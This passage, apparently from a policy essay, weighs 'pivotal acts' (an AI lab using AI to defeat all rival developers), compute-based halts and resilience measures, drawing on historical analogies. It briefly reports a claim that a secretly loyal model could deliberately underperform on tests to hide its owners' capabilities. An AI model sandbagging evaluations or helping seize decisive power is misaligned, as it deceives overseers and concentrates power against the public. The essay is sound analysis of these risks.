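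Supporters of pivotal acts are aware of this problem and want to find the smallest task that would be enough, so that nobody has to give the AI a general instruction to do what is best. Narrowing the task should help, but the AI would still need the ability to defeat every other developer. If the attempt failed, there might be nobody left to try again. This risk enters the expected-value calculation as an added chance of causing the catastrophe, and there is no historical case from which to estimate it.

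The act might also gain less time than its planners hoped. In a 2024 essay on "internal time pressure", listed on the forum page *Pivotal acts*, Thomas Cederborg argued that even if an AI permanently stopped all outside competitors, pressure within the winning side could force that side to launch a more powerful system quickly, before anyone had worked out what goals the system should have. He imagines a political fight over those goals that a proposal with a hidden flaw might win. His scenario is hypothetical, but the Ugandan exiles who replaced Idi Amin had no outside rival for power at first, and they went through two presidents in thirteen months.

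Destroying hardware would, by itself, only delay AI development. Engineers would still know how to make chips, and governments would have a new reason to make them in secret, much as Iraq pursued nuclear weapons in secret after Israel attacked its Osirak reactor in 1981. Rebuilding the most advanced factories would take years, so the delay could be longer than the one that attack caused. To prevent the chips from being made again, the laboratory would have to monitor every government capable of making them.

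### What outsiders can't see

AI companies use new models internally for months before they release them. Forethought cites o3, which OpenAI demonstrated in December 2024 and still had not released in April 2025. Forethought expects companies to keep the most dangerous abilities, such as advanced hacking and weapons research, from the public for safety reasons, and to delay releases longer if concerns about safety and security grow. When Forethought wrote, companies did not have to tell the public what their internal models could do.

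Insiders at an AI laboratory may see a danger before anyone else can, which could be a reason for them to act alone, but it also means that nobody else can check their judgement. China's one-child policy lasted as long as it did partly because officials controlled the evidence, and a laboratory's leaders could control evidence even more completely. According to Forethought, a secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly on tests, so outsiders would underestimate what its owners could do.

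For now, a company that plans something unethical has to worry that an employee will expose it. Once AI does most of the company's research, fewer employees will be there to notice a plan and tell anyone. This makes unilateral action easier to prepare in secret and its mistakes harder to catch, which strengthens the case for protecting whistleblowers now.

Foreign governments would have the same difficulty. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. A state deciding whether to bomb a data centre could easily repeat the mistake of 2003, when American analysts took a lack of evidence in Iraq as a sign of concealment.

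### Chips are easier to find than ideas

The physical side of AI is much easier to monitor. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city. Barnett and Scher think governments can probably see a good deal of one another's projects as long as advanced training needs many thousands of chips.

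A rule against the largest training runs could be narrow. Officials would inspect a limited number of chip factories, companies and data centres, whereas China's birth planners had to monitor the bodies of hundreds of millions of women. Like the gases that the Montreal Protocol banned, the chips come from a small number of manufacturers. The rule also wouldn't require anyone to give up something as important to them as having children.

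But this advantage may not last, because the computation needed for a given level of performance has been falling about threefold a year. If a dangerous system took 100,000 chips to train today, at that rate it would take about 15 in eight years, which is below the 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Forethought reported in 2025 that the cost of developing the best systems was rising by a factor of 2.5 a year, so the most advanced systems would still need huge data centres. But a halt has to prevent anyone from reaching a fixed level of danger, and doing so would take fewer chips each year.

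A halt would slow the fall in costs, because researchers need large experiments to find many of the improvements. MIRI's draft would ban research into such improvements, but enforcing that ban would mean monitoring what scientists work on and publish. This monitoring would make the halt begin to resemble the intrusive regimes of the past.

Critics of a lasting ban argue that it would need an authority more stable than any state so far, with powers it could easily turn against dissidents. Supporters answer that regulation already stops industries and researchers from doing things they want to do, without ending democracy. Both could be right at different times, because searching homes for as few as sixteen chips over a century would go beyond ordinary regulation, such as inspecting chip factories for five years. Some people also think a permanent ban would be unnecessary, because a well-aligned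 AI with a large head start in resources could defend everyone against later systems.

### A halt or resilience

Barnett and Scher argue that their proposed Off Switch would be useful even to people who doubt that AI will escape control, because its monitoring would also help against terrorists and international instability. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as low under a halt and high if companies continue with light regulation. They concede that a halt would be difficult to arrange, would delay AI's benefits and would not be a complete strategy.

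The Baruch Plan shows one reason such an agreement might fail. While the United States was offering to share control of atomic energy, more and more of its officials came to think that it could and should keep its monopoly, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). Officials who believe their country is well ahead in AI may likewise think that it can and should keep its lead.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the whole approach in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, which would give people time to adapt. They argue that keeping powerful AI in a few hands is brittle, because a society that relies on this has no other defence once a model leaks or a developer ignores the rules. They add that this approach concentrates power and requires harsher enforcement as training gets cheaper.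 They would rather make society resilient through incident reporting, whistleblower protection, competition among developers and better defences against hacking.

Barnett and Scher doubt that defence can keep up, since biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against. But the two sides disagree mainly about whether people will get to learn from their mistakes. Societies survived every disaster in the historical cases, and could in principle have done better next time. If the first serious failure of a superintelligence kills everyone, resilience comes too late. Narayanan and Kapoor think such a sudden disaster is unlikely, because new technology spreads slowly. That assumption is weakest inside the AI laboratories, which can use their own inventions at once. Rendall and colleagues note that AI agents already play a crucial part in the engineering there.

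Still, most resilience measures don't require anyone to seize power and would be worth having even if the forecasts of extinction are wrong. A government could adopt them while it negotiated over a halt. They might also make the halt safer, since whistleblowers and competing centres of expertise could expose abuses by the people enforcing it.

### Whether there has ever been a pivotal act

One critic of the idea of pivotal acts challenged its supporters to name one from the past three billion years. He suspected there were none, and that safety would come from many forces pushing in a good direction. For example, developers might put more work into alignment because customers prefer systems that do what they ask, though he did not claim this would be enough by itself.

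A defender replied that the absence of past examples is very weak evidence. The defender saw AGI as a new kind of event, only slightly like the arrival of human intelligence. They also thought that plans without a decisive event seem more hopeful only because they are vague.

The defender is mostly right about the missing examples. A pivotal act has to make a large difference a billion years later, so nobody could confirm that a past event qualified. For nearly all of history, nobody could act on the whole world at once. The United States came closest between 1945 and 1949, but it did not use its nuclear monopoly as Bertrand Russell recommended, so we don't know whether that kind of action would have worked.

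But supporters of drastic unilateral action have no successes to point to. Although AGI would be new, the people involved would still be frightened, secretive and reluctant to give up power. Smallpox eradication, the clearest case of permanently removing a worldwide danger, took many governments and more than a decade of correcting mistakes.

The historical pattern would no longer hold if AI freed an actor from depending on people who could refuse. There is moderate historical evidence that such dependence restrains rulers, from the early Roman dictators to Kapp and the Soviet hardliners, although the Bolsheviks survived a strike by their own officials. The evidence that AI would remove this restraint is weak, because it consists of forecasts about systems that nobody has yet used to take over a country. There is better evidence that chips and data centres are easy to find, which favours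 a narrow agreement made soon over a pivotal act or a ban that has to last for generations.
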